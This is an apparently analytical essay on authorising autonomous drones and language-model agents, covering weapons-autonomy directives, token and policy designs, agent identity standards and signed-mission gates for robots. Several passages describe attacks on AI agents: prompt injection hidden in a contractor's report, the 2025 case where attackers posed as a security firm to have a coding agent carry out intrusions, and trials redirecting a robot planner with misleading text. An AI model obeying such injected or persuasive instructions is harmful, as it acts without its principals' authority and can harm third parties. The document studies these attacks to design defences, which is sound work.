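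Subramanian and Sengupta include permission to delegate among the limits a token can specify, whereas Zagidulin and Caballero regard a ban on re-delegation as counterproductive, for the same reason some of SPKI's designers did.

Subramanian and Sengupta concede that revoking a token is extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, if services check it entirely offline. They prefer an online check, arguing that network access is available nearly everywhere. That may be true for agents that book hotels, but a drone can lose its connection when it flies behind a hill.

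Checking that each grant is narrower than the last also does not limit the total. If the coordinator gave $1,500 each to its flight, hotel, restaurant and transport agents, every grant would pass the check, yet together the agents could spend $6,000 of a $5,000 budget. The captain would have the same problem after giving D-7 and D-8 five minutes of filming each from a five-minute total. Enforcing the total requires a shared count, which two drones cannot keep while out of contact with each other. The captain could instead divide the allowance before take-off, but one drone might then run out while the other has minutes to spare.

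## Rules on human judgement in weapons and machine-readable orders, 2012 to 2026

Policies and tokens can enforce any precisely stated limit, but people still have to decide which limits a weapon needs, and governments have rules about this. The main American one is the Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

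The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It allows such weapons under conditions, and does not require a human to approve every strike. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks.

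The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities, so a drone that only takes photographs is exempt no matter how many decisions its software makes. From here on, we assume that D-7 carries a small guided munition, which brings the drone under the directive.

### The directive as attributes, expiries and approvals

Suppose the major authorises a strike on a radar in area B, to be over by 14:20. Much of the directive has a technical counterpart:

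| Requirement | Counterpart on D-7 |
| --- | --- |
| Complete the engagement within the intended time | An expiry on the release token |
| Stay within the intended area | Position attributes for D-7 and the radar |
| Respect other environmental and operational limits | Attributes such as wind and visibility, if D-7 can measure them |
| If that is impossible, terminate or get operator input | A denial, or an approval step that leads to a new token |
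| Stay within the missions, environments and targets that officials reviewed | Attributes for mission, target type and software version |
| Let operators deactivate functions | A revocation command |
| Use auditable technology and data | An audit record |
| Allow appropriate human judgement | None |
| Follow the law of war | Attributes for a few fixed prohibitions, none for the rest |

An ordinary token expiry does not quite satisfy the directive's time limit, because it limits when an engagement can start, while the directive concerns when it finishes. If the munition takes 30 seconds to reach the ground, a release at 14:19:50 passes a 14:20 expiry check but hits at 14:20:20. The PDP should permit a release only if the current time plus the flight time is before 14:20, which rules out releases from 14:19:30 onwards.

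Under the directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must either terminate or get new input from its operator. D-7 can ask the major for ten more minutes, and the major can sign a new token, but if the link is down, D-7 can only terminate.

Human judgement has no counterpart because the directive doesn't fix a level, and because software can't observe deliberation.

Some of the law of war can be written as machine-readable rules, such as one that refuses every target on a list of hospitals. Proportionality is much harder to encode, because someone has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Devitt (2023) notes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders are legally obliged to make this assessment themselves, in the circumstances of the attack. An authorisation token can record that a major judged a strike on a radar proportionate at 14:08. If a bus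 stops beside the radar at 14:11, the token will still be valid even though the major's judgement didn't account for the bus.

### Memorandum 11 and the update it ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) until 3 September to issue an updated directive, with a review every year. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a November paper on legal controls for AI agents, found no public evidence of whether the update had been issued. Defence news coverage since September also appears to contain no report of one, so it is unclear whether the 2023 text still applies.

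The memorandum requires the new version to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command. It defines that chain as a succession of individuals who exercise authority, direction and control, which is close to a delegation chain that starts with a person.

Another clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. If D-7's manufacturer ran the server that issued the drone's tokens, it could ground the drone by withholding them. An army under this policy would probably have to run the server itself.

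A new directive could also change which weapons need senior approval. Tan (2026) argued in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the definitions need an update because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

The top of the chain of command may also change. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, a memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The 2023 directive makes combatant commanders responsible for keeping autonomous weapons within their approved uses. If the new command owned D-7 but the major served under a regional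 one, somebody would have to decide which commander's key D-7 trusts first.

Australia's rule is easier to turn into data. As Blycha and colleagues describe it, Australian defence policy requires an identifiable person, the Accountable Officer, to answer for the actions, decisions and results of each AI-enabled function. Nobody may transfer that accountability to a technology, and staff must document every delegation and every handover between officers. A policy decision point could refuse any request that does not trace back to a named officer currently in post. However, the policy lets that officer choose how closely humans control the system, so a valid name is little evidence of how much judgement anyone exercised.

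### The authority gap

Writing for the Modern War Institute in June 2026, two months before his article on permission states, Burak Oktenli argued that American policy describes a requirement but provides no mechanism for meeting it. He sees a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene.

This seems mostly right, although the directive does require some design features, such as termination and controls for deactivation, and leaves engineers to work out how to provide them. Written guidance is also easy to neglect. In *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Eisner (2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. Those guidelines cover AI in general, so the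 finding is only indirect evidence about the directive.

Oktenli gives three reasons for the gap:

- **Speed.** A machine can finish acting before its supervisor can respond. If D-7 announces a release two seconds in advance and the major needs ten seconds to read the announcement, the major's right to object is worthless.
- **Harmless steps.** A series of actions can do harm even though each one looks permissible.
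- **Persuasion.** An enemy can talk a model out of its own restraint. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers convinced a model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise, and it did most of the work of attacking roughly thirty organisations.

To counter persuasion, he would put the authorisation check outside the model, at the point of action, where a PEP sits. To deal with speed, he would make the machine pause before a high-stakes action and abort unless authorisation arrives within a set time. He would also match human involvement to the stakes, so D-7 could reposition itself freely but would need a human's approval for a strike. The possible outcomes are to act, hand over to a human, hold or abort.

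Grading actions by their stakes works when the harm comes at a recognisable last step, such as a release, but it can miss harm that builds up over several low-stakes steps. Twenty permitted photographs of a checkpoint, for example, could together reveal when the guards change. To catch this, a rule would have to take earlier actions into account, as usage control does when it counts minutes of filming.

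Aborting is also a good default only when doing nothing is reasonably safe, which is usually true for a strike but not for an ambulance run.

### Advance control directives

If supervisors can't keep up during the action, they could make more of the decisions beforehand. Devitt's chapter proposes this for systems that act too fast for a human to follow, and for those so slow that a human's attention drifts, such as a vessel crossing the deep ocean at a few knots. Before deployment, the commander would sign an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients decide which treatments they would accept if they could no longer choose for themselves.

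The process would work roughly like this:

1. The commander and a team of lawyers, engineers and operational experts run the system through simulated missions. They slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones, so that people can follow them.
2. They decide which actions are acceptable in which circumstances, and the commander signs the result.
3. During the mission, the system compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts only within them.
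4. It records what it did, and gives the commander the record once communications resume.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the document. Authorised missions, terrain and weather could become attributes, and the lines of responsibility could become a delegation chain. The commander's goals, values and risk preferences are harder to encode, because a policy decision point can test whether the wind is below 30 knots but not whether a flight is worth the risk.

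The medical precedent is not encouraging. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives are not linked to the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about what it agreed to. This makes the machine more predictable but leaves the battlefield as unpredictable as before. The proposal is more convincing for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, one of Devitt's milder examples, than for a strike in a town.

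### A vehicle with a 5% limit

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to give machines more latitude. They define "meaningful human control" as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and reject it because it is vulnerable to interference with the link between operator and machine and gives up much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. They would rather commanders treat a machine somewhat like a subordinate officer, stating the purpose and limits and leaving the method to the machine.

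Their example is fictional. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft cannot reach the unit, and the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander chooses one that runs partly under trees. The spoken order has four parts:

- Take the chosen route.
- Put concealment before speed.
- Report immediately if exposure to detection rises above "nominal limits".
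- If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the total expected travel time, "notify me with a recommendation".

On the way, the vehicle slows to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches hospital.

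Suppose that the planned trip takes 60 minutes, so that 5% is three minutes. The order could become this policy, which refuses anything it doesn't permit:

```
Rule 1  PERMIT if  the path is the chosen route

Rule 2  PERMIT if  the path is a detour
               and expected total time is at most 63 minutes

Rule 3  PERMIT if  the path is a detour
               and expected total time is over 63 minutes
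               and the commander has approved this detour

Duty    REPORT if  exposure to detection is above 0.2
```

With the 7% detour, the trip would take 64.2 minutes. Rule 2 does not apply, and rule 3 needs an approval that cannot arrive, so the vehicle stops at the tree with the casualty on board.

Rule 3 is only one reading of the order. The commander asked for a notification and a recommendation, which could mean "tell me and carry on" or "tell me and wait". Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority and call the detour unapproved. A human driver might know from experience which the commander meant, but a policy writer has to choose. Even if the writer chooses "tell me and carry on", the vehicle may still be unable to take the detour. If the writer makes the notification an XACML obligation, the PEP must refuse the detour when it cannot deliver the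 message, so the writer would have to specify that trying to send it is enough.

The conversion runs into other difficulties:

- **Slowing down.** The 5% condition applies only if the vehicle leaves the route. Rule 1 would let it crawl along the chosen route for two hours without telling anyone.
- **Repeated detours.** If the software compared each detour with its latest estimate, three detours of 4% would bring the trip to 60 × 1.04³ ≈ 67.5 minutes. That is 12.5% over the plan, without a single notification. The rules above avoid this by always comparing with the original 60 minutes.
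- **Missing numbers.** "Nominal limits" has no value. The 0.2 is invented, and somebody would have to justify a real figure.
- **Preferences.** "Concealment before speed" ranks acceptable paths, while a PDP only answers whether one path is acceptable. The preference has to go into the route planner, where the access policy cannot enforce it.
- **Purpose.** The soldier's condition appears nowhere in the rules. If the soldier began to bleed heavily, a human driver might leave the trees and take the fast road. Rule 2 permits this, since the trip would be shorter, but nothing in the policy would prompt it.

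A fourth rule could allow up to 66 minutes if the link is down, the casualty is stable and there is no shorter path. It would get the vehicle past the tree, but only because the rule's writer already knew about it. Relying on the purpose instead of an upper limit would be risky, since "save the soldier" could also justify a 40% detour.

Hepworth and colleagues use the story to revise an earlier, more doubtful assessment, concluding that machines can follow a commander's intent and show bounded initiative. The story can't support that conclusion, because they scripted the vehicle's good decisions. They do acknowledge that a real system would need the intent in a form a machine can act on.

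Their concern about rigid orders is still reasonable. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. For D-7, the major could reasonably set strict limits on the munition and allow more latitude on the route home.

### Orders as legal instruments

Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would make orders legally binding and executable. Rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan would become "smart legal instruments", legal documents that software evaluates during the mission. A "legal interlock" would check each act before the machine carries it out and return allow, deny or escalate. The interlock resembles a policy enforcement point (PEP) combined with a policy decision point (PDP), with escalation as a third answer.

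Before take-off, the staff would register D-7, record its accountable officer and load the instruments onto it. If D-7 requested a strike outside those instruments, the interlock would deny the request or escalate it to an identified commander. Each escalation would include a fixed description of the proposed act, so the commander's approval would cover only that act.

While the link was down, the interlock would work from its onboard copies. D-7's authority would lapse outside the area, period and target types specified in those copies. Unauthorised retraining in the field would also trigger revocation. Revocation would help with compliance with the American directive, which requires a new senior review when changed algorithms take a weapon outside what officials approved.

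Tokens and policies already offer most of these functions. AULA adds a registry that ties every machine to a person or organisation legally responsible for it, which would help an investigator or a court. AULA is still largely a design, and Blycha and colleagues list a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation among the open questions. The plan to execute the commander's intent as an instrument is the least convincing part, because the four-part order to the ground vehicle left so much unsettled.

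### Approval without judgement

Approval steps and escalations return the hard cases to a human, who may not have time to think about them. If twelve drones each escalate one strike every five minutes, the major has 25 seconds for each. Every release could carry the major's valid signature even though the major had hardly considered any of them.

Devitt worries that decisions with legal or ethical consequences could become a box-ticking ritual. Devitt draws an analogy with informed consent in medicine to argue that a commander who received only partial or misleading information cannot bear moral responsibility for the approval. Neither can an otherwise capable soldier whose role in the system has shrunk so far that they have no real awareness or choice. A formal approval could then do harm by putting the blame on someone who had little control over the outcome.

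The ground vehicle's detour is a milder version of the problem. The vehicle was already partway round the fallen tree when the commander approved the detour, and refusing would have meant turning back with a casualty on board. The commander therefore had little left to decide, though the approval made the record look orderly.

Designers can give officers more time to judge each request. Oktenli's pause helps if it is long enough for a person to read the request, and the software could limit how many requests reach one officer at a time. It could also refuse a signature given only two seconds after the request appears. An officer can still wait twenty seconds and approve without thinking, so even a record that proves who approved a strike would not show how carefully they considered it. Devitt's simulations may help more, because a major who has seen D-7 mistake a bus for a radar in training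 has a specific reason to check the targets it identifies.

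## Language-model agents and competing authorisation designs, 2025 to 2026

So far D-7's mission software has made only requests that its programmers foresaw. If the staff replaced it with a language-model agent and told it to find out whether the bridge in area B can carry trucks, the agent might photograph the bridge from below, read a contractor's inspection report or ask D-8 for a second angle. No one would have listed these actions in advance. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, contrasts such agents with ordinary software, whose developers know when they build it which services it will call. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, conclude that policy writers may be unable to anticipate which permissions an agent will need.

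The agent works in a loop. A program gives the language model a text containing everything relevant so far, including the captain's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model's reply selects a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the loop repeats until the task is finished. The contractor's report is one of these results, so it is in the same text as the captain's instructions.

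### Prompt injection and the 2025 intrusion

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, so that the model follows them. For example, a contractor's report on a bridge might give the load limit and then include an instruction for any reader to photograph a nearby clinic and send the pictures to an outside address. The model receives orders and reports as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell which sentences come from someone with authority.

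In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci treats prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. At Tymshare, a user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, and the compiler used the company's authority to overwrite it. In the same way, an attacker who injects a prompt naming the clinic gets D-7 to photograph it with the captain's authority.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the cyberattack disclosed in November 2025 shows why a commander can't rely on that training. Oktenli cites the attack as a case of persuasion. The attackers posed as a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. They used a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which believes that the Chinese state sponsored them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping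 in at a handful of decisions. The attackers broke into a few of their targets.

In this case the agent's own users deceived it directly, without hiding an instruction in a report. The weakness was similar, though, because the model could judge whether the work was authorised only from the text it was given, which the attackers had written.

A check outside the model can require something an attacker can't forge, such as a signature. A real security firm has permission from the organisation it tests, so a scanning tool could be built to run only with a token signed by the network's owner. This wouldn't have stopped the 2025 attackers, who ran their own tools and could have removed the check. Such a check helps the major more, because the contractor can feed text to D-7's model but doesn't control the enforcement point that governs access to the camera.

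The model must also have no access to the secrets used in the check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving the model any credentials, for the same reason that Subramanian and Sengupta put an agent's keys in a separate wallet. Neither measure would stop a misled D-7 from photographing the clinic if the captain's token covers all of area B.

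### Connecting an agent to a person

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South and colleagues (January 2025), was an early attempt to adapt existing login systems to such agents. It proposes three linked tokens:

1. A user token, of the kind that login services already issue, identifies the captain.
2. An agent token identifies D-7 and describes its software, abilities and known limits.
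3. A delegation token, which the captain signs, refers to the other two and states what D-7 may do and until when.

A service that receives the third token can check who delegated the task and which agent received it. South and colleagues also suggest letting a model translate permissions written in ordinary language into structured access rules, which a person can review before they take effect. For D-7, the captain could then catch a rule with "area B" instead of "the bridge". The paper presents a design and arguments for it, so we can't learn from it how often captains would catch the mistake.

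In October 2025 the OpenID Foundation published *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which surveys existing standards and finds them adequate for an agent that stays within one organisation and works while its user is present. They fall short when an agent keeps working after the user leaves, crosses into another organisation or passes tasks to other agents, all of which D-7 could do in one flight. The paper also recommends that agents act visibly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating the user, and warns that people who receive too many consent requests will stop reading them.

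### The state of standards

NIST is still at an early stage with agents. Bucci describes a concept paper from its cybersecurity centre that covers identification, authorisation, auditing and defences against prompt injection. Two NIST blog posts came later. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, argues for a strong identity foundation for agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second in the series, followed in October. None of these documents sets requirements that a drone maker would have to meet.

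Three more detailed proposals have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Kasselman and colleagues describe the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The other two proposals, Hardt's and the older *AAuth* by Rosenberg and White (2025), are unrelated but have the same name. Flanagan (2026) complains mildly about the shared name in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, a guide to these proposals.

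| Proposal | Who proposes it | How authority reaches the agent | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS | Engineers from six companies, including AWS, OpenAI and Okta | A user approves a request at an authorisation server, which issues a token | An IETF working group has adopted it |
| Hardt's AAuth | Dick Hardt of Hellō, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard | A person approves a mission, and a server acting for that person decides on each token | Individual draft in its twelfth version, with four exploratory implementations |
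| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | Engineers from Five9 and Bitwave | A caller's personal details lead to a token for that caller's account only | Expired in April 2026 with its central step unwritten |

### AIMS: existing standards in a fixed arrangement

Kasselman and colleagues think many designers of agent systems are reinventing existing mechanisms, so AIMS adds no new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program that needs its own identity, and applies a combination of known mechanisms to it.

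D-7 would first obtain a short-lived credential from a provisioning service, which could check the drone's software and hardware before issuing it. The captain would then log in to an authorisation server and approve the requested access. D-7 would prove its identity to that server separately and receive an OAuth token that identifies both the drone and the captain. This arrangement does not use long-lived keys copied into the agent's settings, which are common in practice.

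Under AIMS, approval given in the middle of a task authorises nothing until the authorisation server has turned it into a grant. If D-7's software shows the captain a button marked "photograph the clinic?" and the captain presses it, D-7 must still wait for that grant. Without this rule, a compromised agent could falsely report that the captain had agreed. The server can send its own question to the captain's phone, although Kasselman and colleagues concede that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to questions that arise partway through a task.

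AIMS can convey the captain's decision reliably but does little to help the captain make it, because it leaves two difficult jobs to others. Somebody has to translate "find out whether the bridge can carry trucks" into a list of permissions before D-7 requests a token, and AIMS doesn't cover how. It also doesn't standardise the policy that a PDP would evaluate.

Still, AIMS has the most institutional support of the three. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an engineer at Anthropic, adapts AIMS to platforms that run many agents for each customer.

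### AAuth for telephone agents

Rosenberg and White address customer service by telephone and text message, where a caller can't log in through a web page. Older telephone bots had a service account with access to every customer's data, and developers relied on the bot to look up the right customer. A language model could hallucinate another customer's identity, or a caller could talk it into moving money out of somebody else's account.

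In their design, the agent asks the caller for several personal details and sends them to an authorisation server. If the details match a customer, the server issues a token for that customer alone. If the model mishears John Smith's birthday as 4 March instead of 3 April, his name, the wrong date and the last four digits of his social security number will almost certainly match nobody, so the server refuses to issue a token.

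The protection depends on how few combinations belong to real people. A birth date and four digits allow roughly 80 × 365 × 10,000 = 292 million combinations, so at a company with a million customers, a random combination would match a customer about once in 292 tries. Adding the name makes accidental matches far rarer, giving good protection against random errors. However, Rosenberg and White point out that a model may already be able to supply a famous actor's birthday, and an impostor with stolen records knows everything the server requires.

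That weakness alone makes the design unsuitable for the captain, because an enemy with a captured personnel file could give the right answers over the radio. The design is also unfinished. An earlier draft of *AAuth* (White, 2025) focused on agents that ask a user for consent and state a reason. The later draft keeps that procedure but has only a note that details will follow in place of a specification for exchanging personal details for a token.

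### AAuth with missions

Hardt's design is more ambitious. Its main addition is the person server, which represents whoever the agent works for. For D-7, it would work roughly like this:

1. An agent provider, such as the army's own identity service, gives D-7 a token that ties its key to its name, normally for no more than 24 hours.
2. D-7 proposes a mission in ordinary prose, and the captain approves it at the person server. A hash of the approved text becomes its identifier.
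3. D-7 gets a token that tells the camera service which person it is working for.
4. The camera service replies with a signed description of the access D-7 needs.
5. D-7 takes that description to the person server, which compares it with the mission and with a log of D-7's earlier requests. If the camera's owner runs a separate policy server, that server has to agree too.
6. D-7 receives a token for the camera and signs each request with its own key, so a thief can't use the token alone.

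Step 4 guards against a confused deputy because the camera service itself signs what D-7 is asking for, and an attacker can't substitute a different service. Step 5 departs further from ABAC. Hardt distinguishes questions that a policy engine can answer, such as whether an agent has read access, from questions of judgement, such as whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. D-7's request to photograph the clinic similarly calls for judgement. Rule 1 of the earlier policy permits it, but a supervisor who reads the mission could ask why a task concerning a bridge requires photographs of a clinic.

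The supervisor may be the captain, who will have limited time for such questions, or an AI system acting for the captain. An AI supervisor would read D-7's explanation of why it needs the picture, and the contractor's hidden instruction may have shaped that explanation, so the attack could mislead the supervisor too. This risk seems tolerable if fixed rules still block the payload and everything outside area B, and the supervisor can only add refusals.

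Hardt's protocol also poses a practical problem for robots because, as he acknowledges, it can't enforce limits on an agent's local tools. A person can approve a list of these tools, but the list only shows when the agent later departs from it. D-7's camera is on the same aircraft as the agent, so it would count as a local tool unless the designers built it as a separate service that requires a token. The person server must also be reachable whenever D-7 requests a new kind of access.

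AIMS and Hardt's AAuth differ largely over how much organisations can agree on in advance. Hardt argues that OAuth suits programs that developers have registered with each service, and that earlier attempts at a shared machine-readable vocabulary for permissions did not spread across organisations. An army that runs its own drones and servers can register them all and set its own vocabulary, which favours AIMS. AAuth looks better suited to a coalition whose members first meet during an operation. Flanagan reports that AAuth is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, so parts of it may be adopted even if the full protocol isn't.

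### The objection to judging one request at a time

All these designs still require a decision on each request, and ordinary ABAC bases each decision on the facts at that moment. Critics say this misses harm that no single request reveals.

The program that reads supply reports and reroutes trucks is allowed to read the convoy timetable for planning and to email contractors to arrange fuel. A hostile contractor could send it a message with a hidden instruction to email back the timetable. If the program follows the instruction, the PDP permits both the reading and the email, and both decisions are correct under its rules.

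Delegation causes a similar problem. Suppose the major allows the captain's task to pass to one drone but no further, and D-7 hands it to D-8. D-8 is an approved drone, inside area B, with a token that identifies the captain. Unless the request also includes reliable information about how D-8 got the task, every attribute the policy checks has an acceptable value. Tallam's objection to attribute rules for agents, mentioned earlier, is of this kind.

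The objection applies to a PDP that keeps no records and receives none. It is weaker against attribute-based rules in general, because "number of handovers" and "has read the timetable" can both be attributes. XACML's delegation profile already follows a chain of policy issuers, and usage control changes attributes as an agent acts. The hard part is keeping such attributes correct when several agents and servers are involved, and the main replies differ on what information should be kept.

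**Relationships.** The Agent Controller Engine uses relationship-based authorisation, which decides by following recorded links between people, agents and resources. In D-8's case, the major appointed the captain, the captain tasked D-7, and D-7 tasked D-8. A PDP looks for an acceptable path from the major to D-8 and refuses because the path has one handover too many. If the staff remove the captain's link to D-7, no agent beyond that link has a path back to the major. This approach handles the chain of delegations well, but it does not address the timetable problem, because the supply program has valid links to both the timetable and the email system. Links are also inconvenient for recording a drone's position, which changes every second.

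**History and budgets.** *Bounded Agents* (2026) addresses the sequence of actions through an agent's session history and fixed budgets. A history rule could bar a program that has read the timetable from emailing outsiders for the rest of the session. This would stop the leak even if the contractor had completely fooled the model. It would also stop a harmless email about fuel, so staff might have to split the work between two programs. One program could then copy the timetable into a shared file and the other could send it. The attackers of 2025 split their work for much the same reason. A history that covers the whole mission, like the log in Hardt's design, is harder to get round than one that restarts with each session.

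A budget is a blunter control that limits even attacks nobody foresaw. If the program may send five messages a day to outsiders, an attacker can make it send at most five a day. But one message is enough to leak a timetable, so budgets work best where harm grows with quantity, such as spending or bulk copying of records.

**One record of authority.** *Provable Authority* proposes a single organisational record for human and machine delegates. Without one, the staff might record the captain's appointment in a personnel system and D-7's permissions in the drone software. If the major relieves the captain at 14:10, D-7's permissions may then remain unchanged after the personnel system is updated. In a shared record, D-7's entry would depend on the captain's and lapse with it. Bucci and Lu argue, with good reason, that human and machine delegates should be treated together because no machine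 produces authority of its own, so every grant to one must come from a person or institution that had it. However, a mistake in the shared record affects officers and drones at once, and D-7 still needs an up-to-date copy when its link is down.

A sensible combination for D-7 would use relationships to check the chain, a mission-wide history to limit sequences of steps, and attributes for time and place. The supply program would benefit most from the history, because it reads text from strangers all day and can do damage mainly by combining permitted steps.

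### Five ways for valid authority to fail

Bucci's threat model, an editor's draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, assumes that nobody has broken into the system and covers valid requests made for invalid reasons. In one real example, an AI agent and a human co-wrote a draft for the IETF on this same subject and submitted it through an open channel. The records showed a valid contributor, but the working group had never authorised the submission.

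Bucci's most original suggestion is to check whether the person who issued a grant can still take responsibility for it. If the captain is wounded at 14:10, the token remains valid until 14:30 although the captain can no longer correct or cancel it. The draft distinguishes people who are available, briefly unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated, and sets rules for each state. An army already has rules about who takes over, but it is hard to detect when they should apply, because an airborne agent receives no signal from either a wounded captain or one whose radio is jammed.

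The draft sorts failures into five kinds. Narrow tokens, signed records, repeated checks and protected keys help with the first four, while the fifth needs someone who knows what the captain meant. On D-7, they could look like this:

- Authority not properly bounded: the task needs only the bridge, but the captain's token covers all of area B, so D-7 may photograph the clinic.
- Authority not properly attested: D-7's log records a photograph at 14:05 but not the token that permitted it, so nobody can connect the picture to the captain's order.
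- Authority not properly enforced: the PDP checks D-7's permission once at 14:00, and D-7 goes on taking photographs after the major closes area B at 14:12.
- Authority not properly authenticated: an enemy program gains the use of D-7's key and sends requests as D-7, and the camera obeys them.
- Authority not properly interpreted: area B has two bridges, and D-7 photographs the wrong one with a valid token and a correct "permit".

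## Signed missions tested on robots and swarms, 2026

Most designs for authorising language-model agents are still specifications, but in 2026 three research groups ran software that checks a robot's authority before it acts. One group tested its check on written commands and the other two worked in simulation, so none used a physical robot.

### A safe action that nobody authorised

Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) point out in *AuthGuard-R* that a robot can pass the usual safety checks, such as whether it would hit something or exceed a speed limit, while doing the wrong job. Their example is a hospital robot that has to carry medicine to nurse station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a notice redirecting packages to station 103, and the language model that plans its movements changes the destination. The trip to station 103 is safe, but the operator never authorised it.

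AuthGuard-R puts two gates between the planner and the robot's controls, and the robot acts only if an action passes both. The safety gate checks physical limits. The authorisation gate compares each proposed action with a mission that the operator signed beforehand. The mission names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects, regions, numerical limits, conditions and expiry time. A language model may help draft the mission, which takes effect only after the operator confirms and signs it.

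Like D-7's token verifier, the authorisation gate rejects altered or cancelled missions, missions meant for another robot and actions outside the listed limits. It also rejects completed missions and tracks where each value in a proposed action came from. The planner can learn from text read by the camera that a door is closed, but that text cannot change the destination. Riskier actions need more approvals: one for ordinary navigation, two for a restricted area, and a set number from a larger group for actions such as disabling a safety device.

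Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions that satisfied the safety rules, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone accepted all eighteen, as the test's design guaranteed. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all the unauthorised actions and still accepted the legitimate ones.

They then ran 240 trials in which they used untrusted text, speech or images to try to change the mission. In half of the trials, a second language model revised the misleading material after seeing how the planner responded.

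| Planner | Misleading material | Planner proposed an unauthorised action | Gate rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

The planners' results are more informative than the gate's perfect score. Replacing Haiku with Qwen would raise the success rate of the fixed attacks from 18% to 83%, which is a strong reason not to rely on a planner's own caution. But both are small, older models, so the rates are weak evidence of how the planners an army would buy now would perform.

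The gate applies fixed rules, so catching the same kind of violation many times mostly retests the same few lines of code. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would block valid work. A gate that wrongly refused a third of valid actions would still accept all seven about 6% of the time. Chepuri and Srivastava give formulas for the delay the gate adds but no measurements, and they leave tests in a full simulator to future work.

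### Emergency actions

AuthGuard-R fails closed, refusing ordinary actions if the mission has expired, the robot's position is out of date or the checking software has an error. A separate policy still allows a few emergency actions: stopping, ceasing to apply dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. Oktenli proposed a similar minimum set of permissions for weapons. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of such checks, adds the options of modifying the refused action or handing over to a backup controller.

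Choosing these actions for D-7 is difficult. A drone with rotors can stop by hovering, which drains its battery, but a fixed-wing drone can't stop at all. Flying home requires a position, which may be what was missing when the check failed. D-7 would need a way home that does not depend on its navigation receiver, such as a compass heading and an altimeter.

Attackers can also exploit emergency actions. In an early trial with Claude Haiku, the mission allowed the robot to return to base. Chepuri and Srivastava had meant to allow this only after a low-battery reading from a trusted sensor, but the encoded policy omitted that condition, so the gate accepted an unjustified return. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. An enemy who could trigger a return this way could end D-7's mission without forging anything.

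But each added condition can also fail in a real emergency. If the battery sensor breaks, D-7 may be unable to return home even when its battery is nearly empty. It seems reasonable to let D-7 hover on request without conditions, but require evidence before it abandons the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava report no tests of their emergency list, so there is no evidence yet on how well such a compromise works.

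### From a radar contact to a vehicle task

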